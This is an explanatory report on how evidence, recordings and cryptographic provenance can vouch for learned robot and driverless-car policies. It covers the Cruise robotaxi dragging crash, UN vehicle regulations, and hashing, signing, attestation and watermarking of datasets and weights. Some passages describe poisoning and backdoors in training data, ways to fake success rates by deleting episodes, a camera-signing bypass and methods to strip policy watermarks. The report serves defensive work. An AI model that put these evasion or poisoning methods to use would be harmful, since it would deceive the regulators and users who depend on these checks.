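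### Patients' outcomes and the next version

Both legal systems call for evidence about patients as well as data, and for a surgical robot the evidence about patients should carry more weight. A recording of an operation normally ends when the surgeon withdraws the instruments, but a bile leak may appear several days later. A demonstration can therefore be authentic, accurate and traceable to a named surgeon and still show a technique that harms patients. A hospital could link each recording to the patient's recovery. This would help developers choose better demonstrations, but it would not show what happens when a robot copies them.

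Evidence about outcomes is slow to collect because serious injuries are rare. If surgeons injure the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, then by the 3/n rule a robot would need 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that its rate is no higher. Even a robot that injured the duct half as often as surgeons do would complete 1,000 operations without an injury only about 22% of the time, so a realistic trial would have to be larger and allow for some injuries. Trials can use more common outcomes, such as bleeding or a return to the operating theatre, but a policy could improve those outcomes and still cause more bile duct injuries.

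A trial also needs a record of which version of the policy each patient had. Without that record, an update halfway through the trial would make it impossible to separate the results for the two versions. Storing a hash of the weights with each patient's record would prevent this with very little effort, and is probably the most useful thing cryptography can do for a surgical trial.

The trial's results apply only to the weights with that hash, and the next retraining will change them. Nobody will repeat a trial of several thousand patients for every update. A change control plan replaces the trial with smaller tests on the bench, in simulation and on recorded cases, but the rabbit study shows how badly recorded cases can mislead. The maker can also release the new version to a few hospitals first and keep the old one ready, but this catches only large or frequent problems. If retraining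 doubled the rate of duct injuries from 3 to 6 in 1,000, the first 300 patients would suffer about two injuries instead of one, and surgeons could not distinguish that increase from chance.

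## Driverless vehicles on streets

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, as a surgeon can with a surgical robot, and it shares the street with people who never agreed to be near it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise lost its California driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it had left out information when describing the crash to officials.

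### What the car recorded

Most of the public evidence on the Cruise robotaxi crash comes from two reports that the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines and draws safety lessons, which both firms had treated as outside their task. Exponent's report is heavily redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included General Motors, and that its report contains nothing on General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

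The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and she ended up in the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

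| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 9 km/h and accelerating |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her, apart from brief intervals |
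| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

A Cruise car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds a pedestrian spent in its lane. A machine-learning model had correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. Koopman considers that a poor reason to accelerate towards someone, and says the car may have broken California's rules on pedestrians in crosswalks.

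The software also predicted the paths of both the Nissan and the woman but did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent found that, after they collided, the Cruise car would still have avoided her entirely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. The braking command came about half a second later, when the car had already covered more than four of the 6.6 metres between them.

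### Why the car moved again

A Cruise car was meant to stay put after some collisions and to pull over and clear the road after others. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent blamed the car's wrong choice on three errors. The software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The last error is apparently what Koopman calls a mapping error. He adds that the car's own body blocked much of its lidar's view of her at such close range.

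The car set off one twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel spin, and the software responded by stopping the car. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

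Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. The engineering body SAE has since changed the term to "mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues documents on vehicle rules.

Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that the car had hit someone, but it was already moving. Koopman's follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that the car should have waited for a person to confirm that it was safe to move. Like a factory's protective stop, this rule would have worked even though the software had misclassified the collision, as long as it had registered one. Waiting cars can block streets, and Cruise had already drawn heavy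 criticism for stranded cars that did so. In this case, a wait of perhaps half a minute might have given an operator enough time to order the car to stay put.

### What Cruise told regulators

Some of Cruise's contractors knew about the dragging almost immediately. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor, based on information from the remote operators, and its crisis team did not work out what had happened until 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 people at the company, including its chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time Cruise was briefing regulators and journalists, but the company did not disclose the same information to every audience.

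| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | San Francisco officials | It showed the full video and discussed the dragging |
| 3 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nothing, according to the DMV; a poor internet connection disrupted the video |
| 3 October | The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA | It reportedly supplied the full video, but did not show all of it or discuss the dragging at the meeting |
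| 3 October | Journalists | It showed a video that ended at the impact |
| 3 and 11 October | NHTSA, in two written reports | Nothing |
| 13–16 October | The DMV | It shared the full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA, in a third written report | It described the dragging, and recalled 950 vehicles |

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging on the morning after the crash. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Quinn Emanuel concluded the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, though Cruise had not verbally pointed out the dragging to them. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the US Department of Justice among the bodies then investigating.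 In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

### What verified data would have changed

Verified sensor data would probably not have prevented the dragging. Nobody has suggested that anyone altered the camera images, which showed the woman's legs. The images would have passed cryptographic checks, and the software would still have misinterpreted them. Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as a reason to look for designs that are inadequate even when they work as intended.

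The map is a partial exception. If somebody had checked it against the street and corrected it, the car might have stayed where it was. The published evidence doesn't show whether the other two errors alone would have made it move. Koopman argues that such cars have to cope with mapping errors anyway, because some are inevitable.

Training data that covered more situations might also have helped. Millions of recordings of ordinary driving, however accurate, may include no pedestrian knocked into the lane by another car. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called tracking the pedestrian in this crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A team with that view would be unlikely to collect or stage such scenes.

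Verified recordings could have helped more with the disclosure failure, but only alongside rules about who receives them. A signature on the video shown to journalists would have been valid, because the clip was genuine, though incomplete. The DMV would have needed a record of when the full recording started and ended, and a right to all of it, to expose the omission. Even having the full video may not be enough, since NHTSA reportedly had it on 3 October and the next two written reports still left out the dragging.

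### A recording that Tesla said it did not have

A similar problem with a car's data was central to a Florida court case. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data the car had saved at the crash, and Tesla said it could not find it.

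An expert working for the plaintiffs then examined a copy of the memory in the car's computer and found that the car had sent the crash data to Tesla's servers shortly after the collision. Tesla later located the data and denied deliberately hiding it. The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected. In August 2025 the jury in Benavides v. Tesla found the company one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unknown how much the data affected the verdict, which Tesla contested.

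In this case, a provenance record showed that the missing file existed and where the car had sent it, which a signature on the file could not have shown. This was possible only because the memory had survived for years and the plaintiffs could pay someone to read it.

### How makers validate a driverless car

Makers usually test driverless vehicles in simulation first. Engineers can replay a recorded drive with changes, such as a pedestrian stepping out half a second later, and run thousands of versions overnight. A safe result is weak evidence unless the simulation reproduces how real sensors and brakes behave. The simulation also covers only situations that somebody has thought of or found in a recording.

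On a closed track, the company can throw a dummy in front of a real car and measure when it brakes. It then tests the car on public roads with a safety driver who can intervene. In a staged release, the company removes the driver in a small area, perhaps at quiet hours, and expands if the results are good. Koopman thinks Cruise removed the driver too early. He argues that a safety driver would have noticed the woman under the car, and might have slowed down before the first impact.

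The maker has to keep monitoring the fleet, and outsiders' recordings can reveal problems that its own checks missed. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its driving software after cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly filmed its cars passing stopped buses.

In a safety case, the maker organizes this evidence into a structured argument, stating a claim, explaining why it should hold and citing evidence for each step. For example, the maker might claim that the car will never move after a collision while someone could be underneath it, and argue that the car stays still until a remote operator has checked all round it. The maker would need evidence that the car registers every collision, that operators answer quickly and that the cameras show enough of the ground.

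An assessor looks for the weakest step in a safety case. If the argument relies on the software to distinguish a frontal impact from a side impact, the assessor should ask what happens when the software misclassifies one. Cruise's car would have failed that check. A safety case can therefore expose a dangerous assumption before anyone is hurt, but only if the assessor thinks to question it.

### How many miles without a death

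NHTSA puts the US death rate at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024, and its early estimate for 2025 is about 1.1. By the 3/n rule, the number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no worse than the 2025 figure is

n ≈ 3 / (1.1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

At the 2024 fatality rate, the required distance without a death is 250 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need about five and a half years to cover 273 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance from 273 million to about 430 million miles.

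The company will have retrained its software many times by then, and each new version restarts the count. The national rate is also an easy benchmark for a robotaxi to beat, because it includes drunk drivers, motorcycles, old cars and fast rural roads. A new car that drives only on city streets at 40 km/h should kill fewer people per mile even if it drives no better than a careful person.

Makers therefore also count events that happen more often. If human drivers on the same streets have one kind of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one are enough to show that the driverless vehicles' rate is no worse. Near misses are even more common. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation on a test of near-miss measures, which used a US dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes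 from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The rate of minor events can help estimate the risk of deaths if both have similar causes. They often do for human drivers, but a driverless car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and still respond badly to a person under its wheels. Safety claims based on low crash counts therefore also need tests of rare, severe situations.

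### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, including EU countries and Japan. The parallel Global Technical Regulation, GTR 26, is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide how to put it into their own law.

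Regulation 185 was not yet in force in autumn 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

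The UN rules on automated driving systems require makers to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Makers need an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible simulation and road tests, and monitoring after release. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says the rules rely on these more than on strict tests with pass marks. This is reasonable, since a maker could tune a car to pass any fixed test, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's skill. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

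Comparing a driverless car with a careful human is useful only if the standard stays fixed. Koopman complains that Exponent changes its standard from one part of the crash to the next. He says it credits the car with superhuman prediction when the car accelerates towards the woman, then excuses the collision as something no human could have avoided. Even Exponent concedes that an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate after the impact.

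The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already gives the EU its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries in the US position are expected to start incorporating the global text or explain in writing why they can't. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, and the proposed topics include behaviour after a crash.

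### Recorders and crash reports

Cars can carry two kinds of recorder. One, the event data recorder, saves measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* notes that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the air bags. Hitting a pedestrian often doesn't deploy them, so an event data recorder might have no record of a crash like Cruise's. US rules specify what an event data recorder must save but do not require carmakers to install one.

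The second kind, the data storage system for automated driving, shows whether the person or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away, has required one since 2021. It logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The maker has to protect the log against manipulation. The log can show whether a driver had switched the system off before a crash, but not what the system detected.

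Regulation 185 requires a fuller record. A correction proposed in April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make camera images mandatory for seven seconds before and seven seconds after a triggering event. If the impact were the trigger, a recording of a crash like Cruise's would begin just after the woman had stepped into the crosswalk. It would include the first five seconds of the dragging and miss the last two. An investigator could have learned from it that the car had moved again, provided it included images from the camera that captured her legs.

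Separately, an NHTSA order has since 2021 required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. Cruise's reports in October 2023 fell under this order, which then set a one-day deadline for the first report of a serious crash. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline to five days. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sought approval in May to continue collecting the reports for three years, with streamlined requirements.

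A longer deadline may improve a first report, since the company has more time to watch its video. It would not have helped with Cruise's second report, which the company filed eight days after its crisis team learned of the dragging. Under Regulation 185, makers will also have to report significant safety events. In both systems, the company that ran the car writes the report, so a regulator needs access to the recordings to check it.

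### Which rules cover training data

UN Regulation 155 requires makers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, and Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. Under Regulation 156, the maker must be able to identify every software version, keep data for checking its integrity, and protect updates from tampering. It must also assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. According to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems in regulated vehicles do not keep learning on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must validate again and release under Regulation 156.

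These rules can establish that a car is running the approved weights, but not what data those weights were trained on. Two voluntary documents come closer to establishing that. One is UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It sets out what a safety case should cover, including how the maker collected and labelled its training data and kept it separate from test data. Koopman was its main author, which may partly explain his emphasis on safety engineering in the Cruise case.

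ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It covers a dataset's whole life, starting with the safety requirements that determine what the data must contain. A developer who follows it would ask whether the data includes people hit by other vehicles. But the answer depends on a hazard analysis done by people, who could still leave out such a crash if they dismissed it as absurd.

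| Rule | Status | Does it specifically address training data? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | Binding where countries apply it | No |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | Binding where countries apply it | No |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Binding where countries apply it | No |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Expected to take effect around the end of January 2027 | It sets no explicit quality requirements |
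| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Binding on the companies it names | No |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Yes, as part of the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Yes, in the most detail |

The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap directly, because cars, like machinery, are in Section B of its Annex I.

Regulators know about the problem. Another paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs examines end-to-end systems, in which one learned model both interprets the camera images and chooses the movement. It finds that Regulation 185 has no explicit requirements for the quality of training data or for controlling the data over time, and says that cybersecurity work has to address poisoning and backdoors. It also raises the question of what a software identification number identifies when the weights, the calibration or the dataset changes. If two versions trained on different recordings share a number, investigators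 could not use it to find out which recordings the software in a crashed vehicle had learned from. WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) had already brought the assessment of datasets into the UN discussions.

The group responsible for Regulation 185 has until January 2029 to draft amendments. A Dutch proposal would require makers to run an audited AI management system covering their data, models and changes. GlobalAutoRegs says this would avoid the need to re-approve every model update, which would suit a company that retrains its cars every month. It would also rely on the company to follow its own procedures under pressure. Cruise had a written plan for responding to a crash, but set it aside on the night of a crash because staff found it "too manually intensive".

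## Signing robot data from the sensor to the deployed policy

UN Regulation 156 doesn't require makers to link a car's weights to the recordings behind them. Doing so takes a chain of signed records that runs from the sensor to the working robot. Engineers have already built many of the links, mainly for car cameras and for distributing software, though each project described below covers only part of the chain. For the block-and-tray arm, the links would be these:

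| Link | What a successful check shows | Whom the checker must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor link | The image came from the paired camera, and nobody changed it on the way | The camera's maker, and whoever mounted and aimed it |
| Signed recording | This recorder signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | The recorder's software and clock, and the operator |
| Dataset manifest | The dataset contained exactly these episodes when somebody signed it | Whoever chose the episodes |
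| Edit record | Somebody states that a named program turned this original into this copy | That person, unless the checker can repeat the edit |
| Training record | The developer states that this dataset produced these weights | The developer, or the maker of secure hardware |
| Model signature | The robot loaded weights that the developer approved | The holders of the developer's key, and the robot's start-up software |
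| Operating log | Nobody has changed the earlier entries since an outsider saved a checkpoint | The software that writes the entries |

### From the camera to the recorder

Image sensors in cars commonly send their data over CSI-2, an interface standard from the industry group MIPI Alliance. The group's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes how to protect that data from the sensor's chip to the chip that processes it. The first specifications date from October 2024, and the group says they also suit industrial machine vision.

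When the system starts, the camera proves its identity to the computer with either a certificate or a previously shared secret. The two set up a session, and the camera then sends its images with a message authentication code (MAC), a short code it calculates from the data and a secret key. The computer repeats the calculation with the same key. If the results differ, the images or the MAC changed in transit.

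CSI-2 equipment could already detect accidental data errors. MIPI Alliance lists a checksum for transmission errors, a counter for lost or repeated frames, and a timeout for missing data. These can catch errors caused by a worn connector, but an attacker who substitutes an image can calculate a new checksum because the calculation uses no secret key.

The framework lets the robot's maker choose whether the camera sends one code per message, per type of data or per frame, and whether it protects the whole frame, part of it or none of it. If the unprotected part contains the red block, an attacker can still move the block in the image. A buyer should therefore ask which settings the maker chose, as well as whether the camera supports the framework.

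Commands to the camera need protection too, since an intruder could raise the exposure until the block disappears in glare, without tampering with the images themselves. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* reports that a specification for protecting these commands followed in December 2025. Only MIPI members can read the security specifications, which makes independent review harder.

A message authentication code (MAC) lets the robot's computer check that an image came from the sensor, but it can't prove this to an outsider. The sensor and the computer share the same key, so the computer could have fabricated an image and calculated a valid code for it. An outsider needs a digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can make.

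### Signing the recording

When an episode ends, the recorder hashes the episode's data and signs the hash together with its own serial number, an episode number, the start and end times, and a hash of the camera's calibration file. The private key should sit in a tamper-resistant chip that makes signatures but never releases the key. CSI-2 security doesn't cover the joint encoders, so unless the robot protects their messages in some other way, an intruder can change the joint readings before the recorder signs them.

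The signed times come only from the recorder's clock, but outsiders can set limits on when the file was signed. Suppose an auditor sends the recorder a fresh random number at 9:00, the recorder includes it in the signed file, and a time-stamping service receives the file's hash at 9:20. The recorder must have signed the file after 9:00, because nobody knew the number earlier, and before 9:20, when the service received the hash. The scene could still be older if somebody fed last week's video into the recorder.

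Nikon's Z6III camera had a similar problem in 2025. That August, Nikon added signing under C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to an image, including which device took it and what edits followed. Within weeks, a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would merge a picture without credentials from the memory card with a new exposure and sign the result as authentic. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

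The camera's own software passed an outside image to the signing step, so the trick required no stolen key or flaw in the mathematics. A robot recorder that signs every file in a folder has the same weakness, because an operator can copy an edited episode into it. A safer recorder would use one key only for data that arrives over authenticated sensor links and a separate key for anything imported.

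### One root for 1,024 episodes

A dataset manifest lists the episodes in a dataset, with a hash for each. A hash tree condenses that list into a single hash, the root. With four episodes, write h1 to h4 for their hashes and H(x, y) for the hash of x and y joined end to end. Then

h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The dataset's owner signs only the root. Someone with a copy of episode 3 calculates h3, asks the owner for h4 and h12, and rebuilds the root from these three values. If the result matches the signed root, the episode belongs to the dataset.

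With 1,024 (2¹⁰) episodes, the pairs merge ten times before one hash remains, so the proof for any one episode needs ten hashes, one from each level. At 32 bytes each, they take 320 bytes, however large the videos are. A plain list of all 1,024 hashes would take about 33 kilobytes, which is also manageable, so the tree is convenient but not essential at this size. For the six million episodes that AMAP CV Lab kept, the list would take 192 megabytes and a proof would take 736 bytes (23 hashes).

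Changing a single bit of episode 700 changes its hash and every hash above it, through all ten levels to the root, so the root no longer matches the signed one. If the owner kept the original tree, an engineer can find the altered episode in ten steps by following the branch that differs at each level, starting from the root. Each hash at the bottom should cover the instruction and other labels as well as the video and joint log, or somebody could swap two instructions without changing the root.

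The tree covers only the episodes put into it. Suppose the arm makes 1,280 attempts and fails 256 of them, and the operator deletes the failures before building the tree. The remaining 1,024 episodes still produce a valid root. A buyer would see a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 80%, and no calculation on the tree could reveal the difference.

If the recorder itself numbers episodes consecutively and signs the numbers, deleting an episode leaves a gap. But if an operator switches the recorder off before a difficult attempt, that attempt never gets a number, so there is no gap. An auditor could compare the hours of motor use stored in the arm with the hours of recordings. This would expose a large discrepancy, though the operator could blame it on practice runs.

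Edits need their own record because they produce new files with new hashes, as happened when Zerith's team filled gaps in its recordings by interpolation. A useful record would include the original file's hash, the program used and its settings, and the new file's hash. In-toto, a framework for recording the steps in producing software, already has a format for signed statements of this kind. If the program always produces the same output from the same input, a checker can repeat some of the edits and compare the hashes. If the company has deleted the originals, the checker can't do this and has to trust the company's record.

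### Checking episodes as they load

A signed manifest helps only if developers check it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on datasets published as lists of web links. When a domain name in the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put different data at the old address. Comparing each download with a published hash would reveal the switch, but large datasets take time to hash, and the check is harder when training programs shuffle the data and mix several suppliers' datasets.

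Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to do this checking on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. For datasets it uses a lattice hash. The program hashes each sample separately, treats the result as a list of numbers, and adds the lists together:

L = h(e1) + h(e2) + … + h(en) (mod q)

Here e1 to en are the samples, and "mod q" means that each number wraps round to zero when it reaches q. The total does not depend on the order of the samples, so Sentry can keep a running total for each supplier while it loads shuffled data, and compare it with the total the supplier signed. A supplier who removes an episode only has to subtract one term.

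Tests of Sentry's dataset checking used about 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. Sentry ran the whole loading process up to 27 times faster than an ordinary processor for the images and up to 10 times faster for the texts. With small batches, checking took 13% of the loading time for images and 5% for texts, compared with 41% and 76%, respectively, on the ordinary processor. The stored hashes made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger.

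The total is complete only after the last sample has loaded, so a robot developer who checks during the first pass finds out about a tampered episode after the policy has trained on it, and has to discard that run. Sentry hashes the raw pixels from before compression, but robot datasets often store compressed video, which may not return exactly the same pixels. The supplier would have to hash the decompressed frames or the video files instead.

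The security of the total also needs more testing. An attacker only has to find a combination of false samples whose hashes add up to the right total, without matching any individual hash. Gan and Ghodsi use a total of only 64 bytes, and they measure its speed but not its resistance to such an attack. They also assume that suppliers are honest, so Sentry will accept poisoned episodes if a supplier signs them.

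### Linking the dataset to the weights

A training record lists the root of the dataset, the hash of the starting model, the training program with its settings, and the hash of the finished weights. Signing the record makes later changes detectable, but the developer could still have written a false one, for instance by naming a clean dataset and training on a larger one.

A sceptic could repeat the training and compare the weights. This is expensive, and the weights may differ slightly even if the developer was honest, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order on each run. A mismatch would therefore prove little unless the developer had made the training exactly repeatable.

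Another approach is attestation, which some processors support by running a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and signing a statement of which program ran there. Gan and Ghodsi describe Atlas, a framework that uses Intel's version of this technology to attest the stages of a machine-learning pipeline, with C2PA records for provenance. They add that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also support isolated computing, which matters because most training happens on GPUs.

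If the isolated program hashes each episode as it loads and hashes the weights at the end, its statement links the weights to the episodes without requiring the checker to trust the developer. The checker has to trust the chip maker instead, and somebody has to read the training program. Attestation would make an attack like BadVLA harder to hide, because the attacker would have to run a modified program with a different hash. It would not protect against poisoned episodes in the approved dataset, because the approved program would still train on them.

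### Checking the weights at start-up

Before the arm moves, its computer can hash the policy's weights and check the developer's signature on that hash. The signed statement should include a version number, because an intruder could otherwise install an old policy with a known fault and a valid signature. It should also cover the calibration and settings files, because a wrong camera calibration can send the gripper to the wrong place even when the weights are correct.

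Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Their GPU version was up to 269 times faster with the hash function SHA3, but at most about 30 times faster on the same GPU with the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special circuits to speed up. A 26-second delay is acceptable for a robot arm that starts once a shift, so the faster method matters more in a data centre that reloads models all day.

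Sentry can also hash each layer of the model separately. If a company retrains only the part of a policy that produces movements, the layer hashes can show that the image-processing part hasn't changed. Engineers might then focus their testing on the movements, though they still need to test the whole policy.

The start-up check runs on the robot, so an intruder with administrator rights, like those UniPwn gave attackers on Unitree's robots, may be able to remove it. Preventing this requires hardware that checks the start-up software before running it. Even then, the robot checks the weights only when it loads them. Somebody who breaks in later might alter them in memory, and the robot wouldn't detect the change until it next hashed them.

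### A log that somebody can replay

After a failure, investigators need to know what the robot sensed and what its software inferred. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) proposes a log of the robot's beliefs about objects and their relations, such as "the cup is on the counter". Each entry has a confidence value and can link to the observation it came from. Replaying the entries in order reconstructs the robot's beliefs at any moment. If a gripper closed on empty air, an engineer could find the image that led the software to record a cup there, and the time it did so.

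Each record also contains a hash that depends on the one before it:

h(i) = SHA-256(i, h(i − 1), update i)

If somebody edits record 200, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 201. Li tested this on 103 simulated recordings of a Unitree G1, logging 50 moments from each. In every log, Li separately altered a record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two and duplicated one. The program detected all 412 changes. Checking an ordinary text log detected none, but that check only tested whether each record had a readable format, so the comparison mainly confirms that the hashes work as designed. The protected log was only 1.72% larger.

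Speed is a more serious problem. The program checks the entire log before adding each record, so adding 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds. A robot that logged its state 50 times a second would produce 500 records in ten seconds. Li says checkpoints or batches could fix this, but the published version doesn't include them. Li also did not release the scripts for these experiments, so other researchers can't yet repeat them exactly.

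A hash chain doesn't detect the removal of its last records, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. The last records are the ones investigators most need after a crash. Someone with full control of the log can also replace all of it and recalculate the hashes. To make both kinds of tampering detectable, the robot regularly sends its latest hash and record count to somebody outside the company, and an investigator can later check that the log still matches them. Records added after the most recent hash was sent remain unprotected.

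### Recognising a policy by how it moves

An investigator without access to the robot's files may still be able to recognise its policy by a watermark, a hidden pattern in the policy's behaviour that someone with a secret key can detect. Guo and colleagues' trigger posture is one kind of watermark. Two other projects add no trigger and instead mark the random numbers that a policy uses.

Policies such as π0.5 turn random noise into a short series of movements. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's owner can watermark these movements by replacing some of the noise with numbers generated from a secret key. These numbers have the same statistical distribution as ordinary noise, so the movements look normal. To test a suspect robot, the owner records its movements and searches for the noise that would make the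 owner's model produce them. The owner then compares that noise with the secret numbers and with numbers generated from 32 decoy keys.

One run may not provide enough evidence, so the test adds up evidence from several. With 16 runs, it detected the marked policy every time in simulation, for two models on two sets of tasks each. Liu and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. The actual rate on unmarked policies was at or below 1% in three of the four combinations of model and task set, and 2.4% in the other.

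A false-alarm rate of that size matters when few robots run a stolen copy. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 robots, of which 10 do. The test would flag all 10, but it would also wrongly flag about 10 others at a 1% rate, or 24 at 2.4%. At most about half of the flagged robots would then be running a stolen copy. The owner could set a stricter threshold, but Liu and colleagues' estimates for much lower error rates come from a fitted curve instead of direct counts.

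A thief can also weaken the mark. With π0.5 on the LIBERO-10 tasks, strong smoothing or added jitter cut detection to below 20% even with 64 runs, while the robot still completed about 95% of its tasks. Training a new model on the robot's outputs reduced detection to chance. Because the mark is in the noise, a thief who gets the weights can avoid it by running them with ordinary random numbers.

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) presents CoNoCo, a watermark that an outside observer can detect from a robot's motion. CoNoCo concentrates the policy's random variation in a secret range of frequencies, and a detector compares the observed motion with the secret signal, frequency by frequency. In a physical test, motion-capture cameras tracked a small wheeled robot as it drove to random targets in 40 runs of 50 seconds each. CoNoCo was among the best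 of the four methods tested, but the paper reports the results as curves of detection against false alarms and doesn't give a single error rate.

In simulation, CoNoCo also worked almost perfectly from ordinary video. However, the camera was stationary and had a full view of the robot, which a security camera in a busy warehouse may not have. The method also needs a policy whose movements include some randomness.

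Such marks seem poorly suited to checking whether a robot is running a certified policy, a use that Amir and colleagues suggest for regulators. Liu and colleagues' mark remained detectable in all four combinations after they retrained the models on additional data. This helps an owner prove theft, but it means a regulator could not use the mark to tell the certified weights from a later, untested version, as they could with a hash. Neither mark shows what the model was trained on, since an owner can add the same noise to a policy trained on clean, mislabelled or poisoned episodes. Guo and colleagues' method does test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, but only by planting a backdoor in that dataset.

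### Who should keep the records

Each step from the sensor to the deployed policy produces hashes, and someone has to store them where the robot's owner can't replace them unnoticed. There are three main ways to do this.

| | Ordinary signed log | Public transparency log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | The robot's owner or maker | One operator, while outsiders watch | Many computers that follow shared rules |
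| What exposes or prevents a rewrite | A checkpoint that an outsider saved | Outsiders who compare old and new roots | The other computers reject it |
| Main drawback | It depends on somebody saving checkpoints | Somebody has to keep watching | Fees or delay, and copies on many computers |
| Best use | One company with an auditor | Files that many strangers install | Many parties who can't agree on a record-keeper |

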